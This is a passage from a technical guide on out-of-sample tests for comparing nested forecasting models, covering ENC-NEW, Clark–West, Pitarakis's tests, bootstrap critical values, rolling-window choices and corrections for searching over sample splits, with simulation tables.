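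This ranking does not always hold. Clark and West (2004), in *Not–for–Publication Appendix of Tables*, applied more tests to their comparison of a no-change forecast with an estimated model, using rolling windows. Across 36 combinations of design, R and P, ENC-NEW rejected a true null in 10.2 to 14.0 per cent of samples at the 10 per cent level. In their first design, it had more power than MSE-F in all 18 combinations. With R = 120 and P = 144, for example, power was 56.8 per cent for ENC-NEW and 51.0 per cent for MSE-F.

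In the second design, MSE-F usually detected the effect slightly more often than ENC-NEW, in 13.5 against 11.6 per cent of samples for the same R and P. Neither figure is much above the 10 per cent that a useless test would achieve, so this reversal gives little reason to prefer MSE-F. The effect could be detected, though. With 1,200 forecasts, ENC-NEW found it in 15.7 per cent of samples, and a test by Chao, Corradi and Swanson found it in 34.8 per cent. That test checks whether the small model's errors are correlated with the extra predictor, so it does not depend on a noisy estimate of the predictor's coefficient.

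### Too few lags

All of Clark and McCracken's results so far assume that the researcher knows how many lags to include. In practice, researchers often choose the number using an information criterion, a formula that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra coefficients. The two most common are the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Schwarz criterion (SIC). The SIC has a heavier penalty, so it tends to select fewer lags.

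In the second design y depends on its last two values, but the SIC chose a single lag in 67 per cent of samples with R = 100. The AIC did so in about 13 per cent. The consequences for ENC-NEW, with x useless and a nominal level of 10 per cent, were serious:

| R and P | Correct lags | Lags chosen by AIC | Lags chosen by SIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40 | 10.8% | 16.2% | 34.4% |
| 100 and 100 | 10.5% | 18.1% | 47.0% |
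| 200 and 40 | 11.0% | 11.8% | 22.5% |

The missing lag explains these rejections. The previous value of x has a correlation of 0.57 with the value of y two periods back. If the small model omits that value of y, x can act as a proxy for it and improve the forecasts. ENC-NEW then correctly detects that x adds information to this small model, but the information is about the past of y. More forecasts worsen the problem because they make the proxy's effect easier to detect. The full-sample F-test had the same weakness, with a rejection rate of 33.1 per cent for R = 100 and P = 40 under the SIC.

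A researcher can guard against this by giving the small model more lags than the criterion recommends. When Clark and McCracken always used four lags, the tests performed much as they did with the correct number but had less power. That loss of power is worth accepting in a study whose main claim is that x matters. The researcher should at least report whether the test still rejects when the small model has one or two more lags.

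Searching over more specifications distorts the tests further. In one experiment with the first design, Clark and McCracken used the AIC to choose the lags of y and x separately. With R = 100 and P = 20, ENC-NEW rejected a true null in 13.5 per cent of samples, MSE-F in 11.6 per cent and the full-sample test in 20.3 per cent.

### Names and software

The same statistics have several names. In the RATS forum discussion, Clark confirmed that the program's "ENC-F" is ENC-NEW. The program's "MSF-F" is MSE-F, which other sources call OOS-F. When P/R falls between two columns of the published table, the program interpolates between them, so its critical values need no adjustment.

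Some software uses the name ENC-NEW for a different calculation. According to its documentation, the *enc_new* function in the forecasting package macroforecast averages the raw difference between the two models' squared errors and applies one-sided Diebold–Mariano inference. That describes MSE-T, not ENC-NEW, although the documentation cites Clark and McCracken's article. The function's inputs are two series of squared errors, which aren't enough to calculate c, because c contains the product e₁e₂ and squaring removes the signs. If the function takes its p-values from the normal distribution, as one-sided Diebold–Mariano inference usually does, it will reject the null hypothesis far too rarely.

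The lost signs also affect Stata's tutorial *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*. It repeats the inflation exercise for 2002 to 2016, with 218 quarters for the first estimate and 55 forecasts. MSE-F is 1.036, below its 5 per cent critical value of 1.453, while ENC-NEW is 1.382, above its critical value of 1.028. But the code calculates e₁e₂ as the square root of the product of the squared errors, which is always positive. When one model forecast too high and the other too low, the true product is negative and the true contribution to c is larger, so the correct ENC-NEW is at least 1.382. The tutorial also uses the critical value for π = 0.2, although P/R is 0.25. Interpolation gives a critical value of about 1.15, so ENC-NEW still rejects the null after both errors are corrected.

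The forecastdom package, by contrast, takes the errors themselves as inputs, and CRAN's *forecastdom* page, in the main public archive of R packages, lists ENC-NEW among the tests it implements. Whatever the package, a researcher can check its output in one line from the two series of forecast errors:

ENC-NEW = P × (mean of e₁² − mean of e₁e₂) / (mean of e₂²)

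## What can be used when the assumptions of ENC-NEW fail?

The published critical values for ENC-NEW apply to one-step forecasts from linear models whose errors have constant variance and whose variables have short memory. A central bank that forecasts inflation a year ahead needs a different test, as does anyone who studies stock returns, whose variance changes over time. The best-known substitute is Clark and West's 2007 test, which requires no special tables and so is also convenient where ENC-NEW is valid.

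### The Clark–West test

The large model's MSE is too high because of estimation noise, and the test adds that noise back. For each period, the researcher calculates

fₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ² + (e₁ₜ − e₂ₜ)²

The first two terms of f are the loss differential, and the third is the squared gap between the two forecasts. The researcher then regresses f on a constant and rejects the population null if the t-statistic is above 1.282 (10 per cent level) or 1.645 (5 per cent level). The ordinary standard error is good enough for one-step forecasts, but longer horizons require a HAC standard error.

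The mean of f is MSE₁ − MSE₂ + m, which equals 2c because MSE₁ − MSE₂ = 2c − m. Doubling c also doubles its standard error, so the t-statistic is unchanged. The Clark–West statistic is therefore the encompassing statistic ENC-T in another form, although Clark and West prefer to see it as a comparison of MSEs with the bias removed.

In the four invented quarters from the previous section, f is 1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. Its mean is 0.15 and its standard error is 0.41, so the adjusted statistic is 0.36. Without the adjustment, the mean is −0.08 and the statistic is −0.19.

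The evidence for using 1.282 and 1.645 comes from tables of simulated critical values, because ENC-T does not have a normal limit when R and P grow together. Clark and McCracken simulated these values for 1 to 20 extra predictors and 20 values of P/R between 0.1 and 20. Clark and West checked all 400 combinations under each scheme. Under the recursive scheme, 1.282 always lies between the correct critical values for the 10 and 5 per cent levels. Under the rolling scheme it does so in 396 cases, and in the other four the correct 10 per cent value is 1.29. A test that rejects above 1.282 should therefore have a size between 5 and 10 per cent in large samples, although Clark and West say they have no formal proof of this.

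A theorem covers one special case, in which the small model has no coefficients to estimate, as with a no-change forecast, and the large model uses a rolling window of fixed length. Under the population null, e₁ is then the unpredictable shock itself, so c has an expected value of exactly zero and the statistic becomes normal as P grows. If the small model estimates even an average, e₁ contains an estimation error that is correlated with the gap between the forecasts, and the expected value of c is no longer exactly zero.

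The normal critical values are slightly too strict, which can change the result of a test. In the study of unemployment and inflation, ENC-T was 1.112, above its own 10 per cent critical value of 1.086 but below the normal value of 1.282, so the Clark–West test would not have rejected the population null.

### How well it performs

Across 48 simulation designs for one-step forecasts, the Clark–West test had a median size of 8.0 per cent at a nominal 10 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the unadjusted test. Two of the sizes in Clark and West's tables are above 10 per cent, although they write that all 48 were between 5 and 10 per cent. These two, 10.7 and 11.1 per cent, both come from a design in which the error variance depends on the predictor.

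The gain in power can be large. These are rejection rates at the 10 per cent level for artificial stock returns that a predictor really does help to forecast, with R = 120, P = 360 and the recursive scheme:

| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted, normal critical value | 3.1% |
| Chao, Corradi and Swanson | 6.1% |
| Clark–West, normal critical value | 19.0% |
| Clark–West, bootstrap critical value | 27.0% |
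| Clark–West, simulated critical value | 28.0% |

Even 28 per cent is low, because the predictor's effect is tiny. Clark and West describe the predictor as lowering the MSE by about 5 per cent, but the parameters they list imply a reduction of only about 0.2 per cent. In their design based on output growth, where the effect is strong, the Clark–West test detected it in 96 per cent of samples with rolling windows of 80 quarters and only 40 forecasts, compared with 54 per cent for the unadjusted test.

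In the stock-return design, most of the adjustment's advantage comes from centring the statistic correctly. When Clark and West set both tests' critical values to give a size of exactly 10 per cent, power was 26.8 per cent with the adjustment and 23.4 per cent without it. A researcher with the correct critical values for the unadjusted statistic therefore loses much less power than the first comparison suggests.

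### Output growth and stock returns

Clark and West applied the test to two US data sets. The first is the quarterly output growth discussed earlier, where the large model adds an index of economic activity to an autoregression (P = 80). The second is monthly stock returns in excess of the interest rate, with forecasts from 1964 to 2004 (P = 492), where the small model is an average and the large model adds the ratio of dividends to prices.

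| Target and scheme | MSE, small model | MSE, large model | m | Unadjusted t | Adjusted t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 2.07 |
| Output growth, recursive | 3.80 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 2.07 |
| Stock returns, rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.67 | −2.00 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns, recursive | 18.91 | 19.14 | 0.68 | −0.63 | 1.17 |

In the first row, the large model forecasts slightly worse than the small one, yet the test rejects the population null at the 5 per cent level. The mean of f is 1.04, so c is 0.52 and the best weight on the large model is 0.52/1.09, or 48 per cent. The large model's MSE is 3.93. Subtracting m gives an "adjusted" MSE of 2.84, which is easily mistaken for the accuracy of actual forecasts.

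The stock-return results are less clear. Under the rolling scheme, the unadjusted statistic is −2.00, so a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test would find the average significantly more accurate than the dividend model. This is a fair conclusion about the two sets of forecasts, but it does not show that dividends are uninformative. Estimation noise accounts for the whole gap, and the adjusted statistic of 0.04 is not evidence either way. Under the recursive scheme, the adjusted statistic is 1.17, which is below 1.282 but above the tabulated 10 per cent critical value for ENC-T. Clark and West count this as "some statistical evidence" of predictability. This evidence is weak because it depends on both the scheme and the choice of critical value.

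### Longer horizons and changing variance

A regression forecast for several periods ahead can be direct or iterated. A direct forecast comes from regressing the future value, say inflation four quarters from now, on today's predictors. An iterated forecast comes from applying a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each forecast into the next. Clark and McCracken (2005), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, derived the limiting distributions of the tests for direct forecasts and left iterated forecasts to later research.

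With one extra predictor x, the limit of ENC-NEW is the usual one multiplied by a weight:

weight = long-run variance of xu / (variance of x × variance of u)

Here x is measured after removing whatever the small model's predictors explain. If the forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant, the weight is 1 and the published table applies. Otherwise the weight can be much larger.

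Suppose the target is average growth over the next four quarters, and growth itself is unpredictable. Successive errors share three of their four shocks, so their correlations at lags of one, two and three quarters are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Let x be unrelated to these shocks, with autocorrelations of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Then

weight = 1 + 2 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.73) ≈ 3.5

For P/R = 1, the 10 per cent critical value rises from 0.98 to about 3.5. A researcher who used the published table would find predictive content far too often.

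Changing variance has a similar effect. If x is normally distributed and the variance of u is proportional to the square of x, the weight is 3 even for one-step forecasts. Clark and West simulated such a design, and it produced the two rejection rates above 10 per cent. Their test still performed reasonably well because a single weight multiplies both c and its standard error and so cancels from the t-statistic. The tables for ENC-T and MSE-T therefore remain valid in large samples when k2 = 1, whatever the horizon. This result does not extend to two or more extra predictors, because each generally has its own weight.

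### Simulated and bootstrap critical values

One solution is to estimate the weights and simulate the limiting distribution. Clark and McCracken fit the small model to the full sample, multiply its residuals by the predictors, and estimate the long-run variance of the products. Rescaling this by the variances of the predictors and errors gives a k2 × k2 matrix whose eigenvalues are the weights. They then simulate k2 random walks, combine them using these weights, and repeat this 5,000 times. The 90th percentile of the results is the 10 per cent critical value.

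The other solution is a bootstrap that imposes the population null:

1. Estimate an autoregression for the target, leaving out x, and an equation that predicts x from past values of both series. Save the residuals.
2. Correct the coefficients for the bias that affects autoregressions in small samples.
3. Build artificial series from these equations, using residuals drawn at random with replacement. In these series x cannot help to predict the target.
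4. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial data, including every re-estimation, and calculate the test statistic.
5. Do this 999 times and take the critical value from the distribution of the results.

If the error variance changes over time, drawing residuals at random destroys that pattern. The wild bootstrap preserves it by keeping the residuals in their original order and multiplying each one by a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

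Simulated critical values work well for only some statistics. In a design based on output growth and the gap between long and short interest rates, with R = 100 and P = 40, MSE-F had a size of 10.0 per cent one quarter ahead and 12.4 per cent twelve quarters ahead. ENC-NEW had a size of about 15 per cent at every horizon. The t-statistics did much worse at long horizons. In a design based on inflation and capacity utilization, the size of ENC-T rose from 11.8 per cent at one quarter to 29.7 per cent at twelve. Clark and McCracken attribute this to the standard error, which is imprecise when 40 forecasts overlap so heavily.

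The Clark–West test with normal critical values has the same weakness. In forecasts of simulated stock returns twelve months ahead, it rejected a true null in 18.8 per cent of samples with R = P = 120 under the rolling scheme. With 720 forecasts, the rate fell to 11.8 per cent. Bootstrapping the same statistic gave rates of 11.2 and 10.6 per cent, respectively.

Those results may overstate how well the bootstrap performs, because Clark and West gave it the correct equations for both series. Clark and McCracken selected the bootstrap's lags separately in each sample, as a researcher would have to, and sizes were still close to 10 per cent. In the output design, the four statistics had sizes between 10.1 and 12.1 per cent for forecasts four quarters ahead with R = 60 and P = 80.

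Once the bootstrap has dealt with size distortions, the statistic should be chosen for its power, and ENC-NEW performs best. In the output design, four quarters ahead with R = 100 and P = 40, ENC-NEW detected a real effect in 70.2 per cent of samples, compared with 53.1 per cent for MSE-F, 47.8 per cent for ENC-T and 34.4 per cent for MSE-T. All the tests tend to lose power as the horizon grows. The power of ENC-T, for instance, fell from 73.8 per cent at one quarter to 21.3 per cent at twelve.

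Clark and McCracken used the wild bootstrap to test whether capacity utilization in manufacturing helps predict US core inflation. Over 1976 to 2004, the model with utilization had a lower RMSE than an autoregression at every horizon they tried, and the improvement was significant in all four tests.

### Restoring a normal distribution

Pitarakis instead changes the statistic so that it has a normal limit. The usual comparison is degenerate because, under the population null, the same squared shocks appear in both MSEs and cancel. He avoids this by averaging the two models' errors over different but overlapping parts of the evaluation period.

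Suppose there are 100 forecasts. We calculate the small model's MSE over all 100 and the large model's over the first 90. If the extra predictors are useless, both sets of errors are close to the true shocks u, and the difference is approximately

0.1 × (average u² in the last 10 periods − average u² in the first 90)

This quantity is approximately normal in large samples, and its standard error does not collapse. If u is normal with variance 1, the standard error is 0.047. The test rejects at the 10% level when the small model's MSE is higher by more than 1.282 standard errors, and at the 5% level when it is higher by more than 1.645.

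In the formula, the randomness that makes the statistic normal comes from whether the last ten periods happened to be noisier than the rest. This has nothing to do with the extra predictors, and it makes their real predictive content harder to detect. To limit this problem, the researcher should make the two parts nearly equal, but if they are too similar, the statistic becomes almost degenerate again.

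Pitarakis recommends a version that averages over many choices of the small model's part. With his preferred settings, the large model's part is the first 90 per cent of the forecasts, while the small model's part varies from the first 80 per cent to all of them. He also uses the Clark–West adjustment, which adds back the squared difference between the two models' forecasts. This makes the test considerably more powerful without changing its limiting distribution under the null. In one design with 500 observations, the adjustment raised the power of the simpler test, which does not average, from 50.9 to 80.3 per cent.

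The theory covers one-step forecasts under the recursive scheme. It allows for changing variance if the researcher uses a HAC variance estimate, and for highly persistent predictors, which ENC-NEW's theory excludes. The adjusted, averaged test had less of an advantage in the simulations. Its power was about the same as the Clark–West test's in most cases, even though the Clark–West test rejected a true null only about 6 or 7 per cent of the time with 500 observations. Persistence did not harm the Clark–West test much either. Its size was between 6.0 and 8.5 per cent with a predictor whose autocorrelation was 0.98.

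A lasting change in the error variance is a more serious problem for the new test. In the example with 100 forecasts, suppose the variance of u is 1 for the first 90 periods and 2 for the last 10. The small model's MSE is then higher by about 0.1 even if the extra predictors are useless. The estimated standard error would be about 0.055, so the statistic would be near 1.8 on average, above the 5 per cent critical value. A financial crisis at the end of the record could therefore be mistaken for predictive content. Pitarakis's assumptions rule out such a break, so a researcher should plot the squared errors to check for one before using the test.

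### A version for longer horizons

Pitarakis later extended the idea to direct forecasts several steps ahead in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*. The quantity c equals the mean of e₁² minus the mean of e₁e₂. He replaces the second mean with a simple average of two sub-means, one from the first part of the evaluation period and one from the rest. If the first part contains a share μ of the forecasts, the numerator becomes

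c + (μ − ½)(A − B)

where A and B are the two sub-means of e₁e₂. No data are lost, and the added term makes the limit normal as long as μ is not one half. With μ = 0.5 the term vanishes and the degeneracy returns.

The choice of μ has a large effect on power. With 500 observations, one-step forecasts and a moderately useful predictor, raising μ from 0.30 to 0.45 increased power from 30.5 to 72.8 per cent. Size stayed between 10 and 12 per cent. It was somewhat higher at long horizons, reaching 14.6 per cent in a difficult case with 250 observations, 24-step forecasts and μ = 0.30.

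An application to inflation in 23 countries shows how sensitive the result can be to the choice of μ. The small model forecasts a country's inflation one year ahead from its past inflation, and the large model adds average inflation across all the countries. At the 5 per cent level, μ = 0.40 and μ = 0.45 led to the same conclusion in 19 countries, but to different conclusions in Denmark, Finland, Greece and Austria. Denmark's p-value was 0.431 with μ = 0.40 and 0.000 with μ = 0.45, while the large model's RMSE was 0.8 per cent higher than the small model's.

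Moving μ from 0.40 to 0.45 roughly halves the standard error but leaves c unchanged, so a small positive c can become significant. There is no theoretical reason to stop at 0.45 rather than 0.44 or 0.46. A researcher should fix μ before seeing the results and also report results for a few other values. A finding like Denmark's deserves little confidence.

### Estimated factors

Many macroeconomic forecasters have a hundred or more possible predictors. They often assume that a few unobserved series, called factors, drive most of the movement in these predictors, and they add estimates of the factors to an autoregression. The extra predictors in the larger model are then estimates themselves, which the theory of ENC-NEW does not allow for.

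Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2017) showed that the limiting distributions of Clark and McCracken's tests still hold under certain conditions, including strong loadings. If many of the series respond only weakly to the factors, the data contain less information about the factors. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, prove that Pitarakis's tests remain asymptotically normal in this case, provided the loadings are at most moderately weak. They estimate the factors by principal components, a standard method that finds the combinations of series that capture the most shared variation.

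They also found a flaw in Pitarakis's own simulations with factors. He had estimated the factors once, in advance, instead of re-estimating them at each forecast date. A forecaster could not have done this, because the later data would not yet have existed. Anyone testing a factor model should re-estimate the factors at every date, along with the regression.

Morico and Stauskas (2025) estimate factors by averaging series within groups in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*. One widely used US database, for example, sorts its monthly series into eight groups such as prices, housing and the labour market, which gives eight averages. There may be fewer than eight true factors, but the surplus averages do not affect the limiting distribution of these tests. In the corresponding version of Clark and McCracken's tests, k2 is the number of averages, so each surplus average changes the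 critical value. Morico and Stauskas's results also allow for persistent factors and for breaks in the loadings.

Margaritella and Stauskas think Pitarakis's tests should become the standard for comparing nested models. The tests are easy to use, which is an advantage with factors, where the alternatives often require simulation. But the results for Denmark and the tests' sensitivity to changes in variance are good reasons to report a second test.

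### Models that overlap

Two models can share some predictors without either containing the other. Suppose both include an autoregression for inflation, but model A adds unemployment and model B adds oil prices. If unemployment and oil prices are equally useful, the models are equally accurate but make different errors, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic can be approximately normal. If neither is useful, both models reduce to the same autoregression and the loss differential is degenerate, as with nested models.

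When each model has one useless predictor, estimation error raises both MSEs by about the same amount, so the expected difference in MSE is close to zero. The standard error of the difference still shrinks towards zero, and the ratio of the difference to its standard error is not guaranteed to be normally distributed. If model A adds four useless predictors and model B adds one, the comparison is also biased against model A, because its expected MSE is higher by about 3σ²/R.

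The researcher does not know in advance whether the models coincide or differ. Valentina Corradi, Jack Fosten and Daniel Gutknecht designed a test that works in both cases. The test adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If the models coincide, the disturbance keeps the ratio from becoming zero divided by zero. If they differ, its effect disappears as the sample grows.

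A simpler first step is to use ENC-NEW to compare each model with the shared autoregression. If neither test rejects, there is little reason to prefer either set of extra predictors or to compare the two models directly.

### Choosing a test

| Situation | Test | Critical values | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step forecasts, constant error variance | ENC-NEW | Published tables | Include enough lags in the small model |
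| The same, without special tables | Clark–West | 1.282 or 1.645 | Slightly too few rejections |
| One-step forecasts, changing variance, one extra predictor | Clark–West | 1.282 or 1.645, or the ENC-T table | The ENC-NEW table is not valid |
| One-step forecasts, changing variance, several extra predictors | ENC-NEW | Wild bootstrap | The bootstrap needs a reasonable model of the predictors |
| Direct forecasts several steps ahead | ENC-NEW | Bootstrap | Low power at long horizons |
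| Very persistent predictors, recursive scheme | Pitarakis's adjusted, averaged test, alongside Clark–West | 1.282 or 1.645 | Sensitive to breaks in the error variance |
| Estimated factors, strong loadings | ENC-NEW | Tables if its other conditions hold | Re-estimate the factors at every date |
| Estimated factors, moderately weak loadings | Pitarakis's tests | 1.282 or 1.645 | Report several tuning choices |
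| Overlapping models | Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht | Normal | First check each model against the shared part |

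## How is a rolling-window evaluation run, and how much does the window matter?

All of these tests need two series of forecast errors, one from each model. Researchers usually generate the errors from past data by re-estimating both models every month, using only data up to that month, as a forecaster at the time would have done. This procedure involves many small choices that can affect the test result.

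### The procedure

These are the steps under the rolling scheme, for forecasts h periods ahead:

1. Fix the window length R, the horizon h, and the variables and lags in each model. Later information can enter here if the researcher chooses the lags on the full sample. An information criterion should use only the first R observations, or the researcher should apply it afresh in every window.
2. Estimate both models by least squares on observations 1 to R. Any scaling or detrending should use only these observations. (Subtracting a full-sample average from a predictor is harmless in a least-squares regression with a constant, because the forecasts don't change. It can matter in penalized regressions, and so can measuring output relative to a trend fitted to the whole record.)
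3. Forecast period R + h with each model, using only predictor values that were known in period R.
4. Record both errors, e₁ and e₂.
5. Move the window forward by one period, dropping the oldest observation and adding the newest, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are P pairs of errors. If a model has a tuning setting, such as the strength of a penalty, the researcher should choose it within each window or fix it in advance. Picking the setting with the lowest error over the P forecasts uses the outcomes to improve the forecasts of those same outcomes.
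6. Calculate the test statistic from the two series of errors.
7. Compare it with the critical value for the rolling scheme, the number of extra predictors k2 and the ratio P/R.

*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) gives the total number of observations as R + P + h − 1. With 240 months of data and an estimation window of R = 120 months, the number of forecasts P is therefore 120 at a one-month horizon (h = 1) and 109 at a twelve-month horizon (h = 12).

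| | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast made at the end of | month 120 | month 120 |
| Target of the first forecast | month 121 | month 132 |
| Latest data pair used to estimate it | predictor from month 119, outcome from month 120 | predictor from month 108, outcome from month 120 |
| Pairs in each window | 119 | 108 |
| Last forecast made at the end of | month 239 | month 228 |
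| Number of forecasts, P | 120 | 109 |

When forecasting twelve months ahead, it is easy to make the serious mistake of estimating the models on an outcome they are supposed to forecast. If a program pairs each month's predictor with the outcome twelve months later and estimates the models on the first 120 rows, the last row contains the outcome for month 132, which is the first forecast target. The estimation sample should end with the outcome for month 120, paired with the predictor from month 108.

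The 109 forecasts at the longer horizon also provide less evidence than 109 independent forecasts would. If the target is growth or a return over the whole twelve months, neighbouring targets share eleven of their twelve months, and months 121 to 240 contain only ten non-overlapping years. As with other forecasts several steps ahead, the researcher should bootstrap the critical values.

### Rolling, recursive and fixed schemes

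A short window adapts quickly when the economy changes, but its estimates are noisier. Suppose, for example, that we forecast a series by its past average. The series has a mean of zero until month 160 and 0.5 afterwards, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knew the mean would still have an expected squared error of 1. The table gives the additional error for a forecast made at the end of month 200, with and without the shift in the mean.

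| Scheme | No shift | Shift 40 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling, R = 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Rolling, R = 120 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Recursive, months 1 to 200 | 0.005 | 0.165 |
| Fixed, months 1 to 120 | 0.008 | 0.258 |

Without a shift, the recursive scheme is best because it uses all the data. Forty months after the shift, two thirds of the 120-month window and four fifths of the recursive sample are out of date. A shift of only 0.2 would make the 40-month window more accurate than the 120-month window at this date. By month 280, the 120-month window would contain only new data and would again be the more accurate of the two.

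When the models are nested, a short window also makes the large model less likely to have the lower MSE. Each unneeded coefficient adds σ²/R to that model's expected MSE, and this amount triples when the window length R falls from 120 months to 40.

The choice of scheme also affects whether the loss differential d is stationary. Under the recursive scheme, the estimates improve as the sample grows, so d cannot be exactly stationary. Diebold acknowledges this but thinks the departure may be small enough to ignore. With rolling windows, estimation noise stays roughly constant, which fits Assumption DM better.

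### Choosing R and P

Researchers divide their data in very different ways. Rossi and Inoue list exchange-rate studies with windows of 120 and 216 months, and others with windows of 42, 59 and 104 quarters. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) gives examples of studies that use the first 20 years for estimation and others that reserve the last 10 or 20 years for evaluation. One textbook recommends splitting the sample near its end.

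That advice is poor if the aim is to detect predictive content. Hansen and Timmermann studied MSE-F under the recursive scheme, where ρ is the share of the sample used for the first estimate. They proved that a useful predictor raises the centre of the statistic by an amount proportional to 1 − ρ, while the statistic's spread under the population null is proportional to √(1 − ρ). The ratio of the shift to the spread is therefore proportional to √(1 − ρ), which makes it three times as large when the evaluation starts after 10 per cent of the data as when it starts after 90 per cent. Their power calculations confirm that starting the evaluation early is best.

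This result assumes stable coefficients and a sample large enough for the theory to apply. In a 240-month sample, starting the forecasts after month 24 would leave few observations for first estimating a model with several predictors. Many forecasts would also come from poorly estimated models, which matters if the researcher wants to know how accurate the large model would be today.

Under the rolling scheme, R sets both the window length and the date of the first forecast. In the 240-month example, R = 60 gives 180 forecasts starting in month 61, and R = 120 gives 120 forecasts starting in month 121. If the results differ, the cause could be the window length or the extra 60 months of evaluation. The researcher can separate the two by starting both evaluations in month 121, with months 61 to 120 as the first short window.

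### Trying several windows

A researcher who tries several windows and reports only the best result will find predictive content too often. If five tests at the 5 per cent level were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 23 per cent. Tests with different windows share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

Hansen and Timmermann calculated how often MSE-F rejects a true population null at one or more of the possible starting dates between 10 and 90 per cent of the sample:

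| Extra predictors | Tests at the 10% level | Tests at the 5% level | Tests at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |

The false rejections tend to occur with late starting dates. With one extra predictor, searching only over starting dates between 80 and 90 per cent of the way through the sample raises the error rate above 10 per cent. A significant result from a short evaluation at the end of the sample is therefore suspect, unless the researcher had a reason to choose that date in advance. Hansen and Timmermann add that the problem can arise even if each researcher tries only one date, because researchers as a group may have tried many and learned which ones give significant results.

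Their remedy is to calculate the p-value for every starting date and compare the smallest with a stricter threshold. For an overall significance level of 5 per cent, the smallest p-value must be below 0.013 with one extra predictor and 0.011 with two. For three to five, their table gives 0.001, which is probably a misprint for a value just below 0.01, since the smallest p-value fell below 0.01 in only about 5.5 per cent of samples in their simulations.

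They applied the method to US inflation, comparing an autoregression with a model that adds four factors estimated from 131 economic series. The p-value was close to 1 for evaluations starting in the mid-1970s but below 0.10 for many starting dates after 1980. The smallest was about 0.02, which would be significant at the 5 per cent level on its own but is not after the correction.

Rossi and Inoue studied the same problem for rolling windows. They simulated 200 observations and used ENC-NEW to test one extra predictor at the 5 per cent level. In one case the predictor was useless throughout, and in the other it affected the target only in the first 80 periods.

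| Procedure | Useless predictor | Useful in the first 80 periods only |
|---|---|---|
| R = 20 | 6.3% | 92.5% |
| R = 40 | 5.8% | 90.2% |
| R = 80 | 5.2% | 23.2% |
| R = 120 | 5.5% | 20.7% |
| Best of five windows, uncorrected | 14.5% | 95.9% |
| Best of all windows from 30 to 170, uncorrected | 19.9% | 97.5% |
| Largest statistic, corrected critical value | 6.3% | 93.5% |
| Average statistic, corrected critical value | 5.4% | 64.7% |

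The last two rows show their remedies, which calculate ENC-NEW for every window between 15 and 85 per cent of the sample and take either the largest value or the average. With one extra predictor, the 5 per cent critical values are 5.21 for the largest and 1.72 for the average. The same approach works for the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Without this correction, searching over all windows with that statistic rejected a true null in 17.5 per cent of samples.

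The table also shows that a single window can miss a temporary effect. With R = 80, the first forecast comes after the effect has ended, so the predictor has no predictive content during the evaluation. The test still rejects in 23.2 per cent of samples, but these rejections are not evidence that the predictor helped during that period. They occur mainly because the early windows contain data from when the effect was present. The coefficient estimated from those windows is far from zero, which pushes the two forecasts apart and makes ENC-NEW vary more than twice as much as it does under the distribution used for its critical values.

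Correcting for the search over window lengths reduces power. When the predictor was useful only in the first 40 periods, a researcher who happened to choose R = 20 detected it in 44.5 per cent of samples. The corrected test based on the largest statistic detected it in 27.5 per cent, and the one based on the average statistic in 7.5 per cent. The average test mainly suits effects that last long enough to show up at most window lengths.

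Rossi and Inoue applied both remedies to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008 and got very different results. They compared a no-change forecast with two economic models, one based on interest-rate differences and the other on differences in inflation and output, for a total of 17 currency-model pairs. With R = 120, ENC-NEW rejected the population null at the 5 per cent level for four pairs. The test using the average statistic across windows also rejected for four, but the test using the largest statistic rejected for 13. Most of the additional evidence came from short windows, which Rossi and Inoue attribute to unstable relationships.

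Another possible explanation is that a single critical value for all windows is much easier to exceed by chance when the window is short. For one extra predictor, the standard deviation of ENC-NEW under the population null is about √(P/R), which is 2.4 when the window is 15 per cent of the sample and 0.4 when it is 85 per cent. Hansen and Timmermann prefer to combine p-values because p-values are comparable across splits.

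Some of the exchange-rate statistics also suggest that the theory does not fit these data. For the Swedish krona and the interest-rate model, ENC-NEW with R = 120 was −22.28, about six times as far from zero as the 5 per cent critical value of 3.72. Such a value should almost never occur under the population null, and predictive content would raise the statistic. If the statistic can be this negative, its true spread must be larger than the theory implies, so the large positive values are weaker evidence than they appear.

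### When relative accuracy changes over time

A researcher can fix R and test whether one model was more accurate during part of the evaluation, instead of searching for the best window. Averaging over the whole record can hide such a difference. Suppose there are 120 forecasts, and d averages 0.5 in the first 60 periods and −0.5 in the last 60. The large model was more accurate at first and the small model later, but the overall mean of d is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test will almost never reject equal accuracy.

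Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. In the earlier one-predictor example, the large model forecasts better only if c²v exceeds σ²/R. If the predictor becomes less variable, v falls and the large model can lose its advantage even though c has not changed. Conversely, a shift in a constant that both models include may affect both sets of errors equally and cancel from d.

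The fluctuation test, from Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, looks for periods in which one forecast was better. The researcher averages d over a moving stretch of m forecasts (m is separate from the estimation window R) and calculates

F = √m × (average of d over the stretch) / (square root of the long-run variance)

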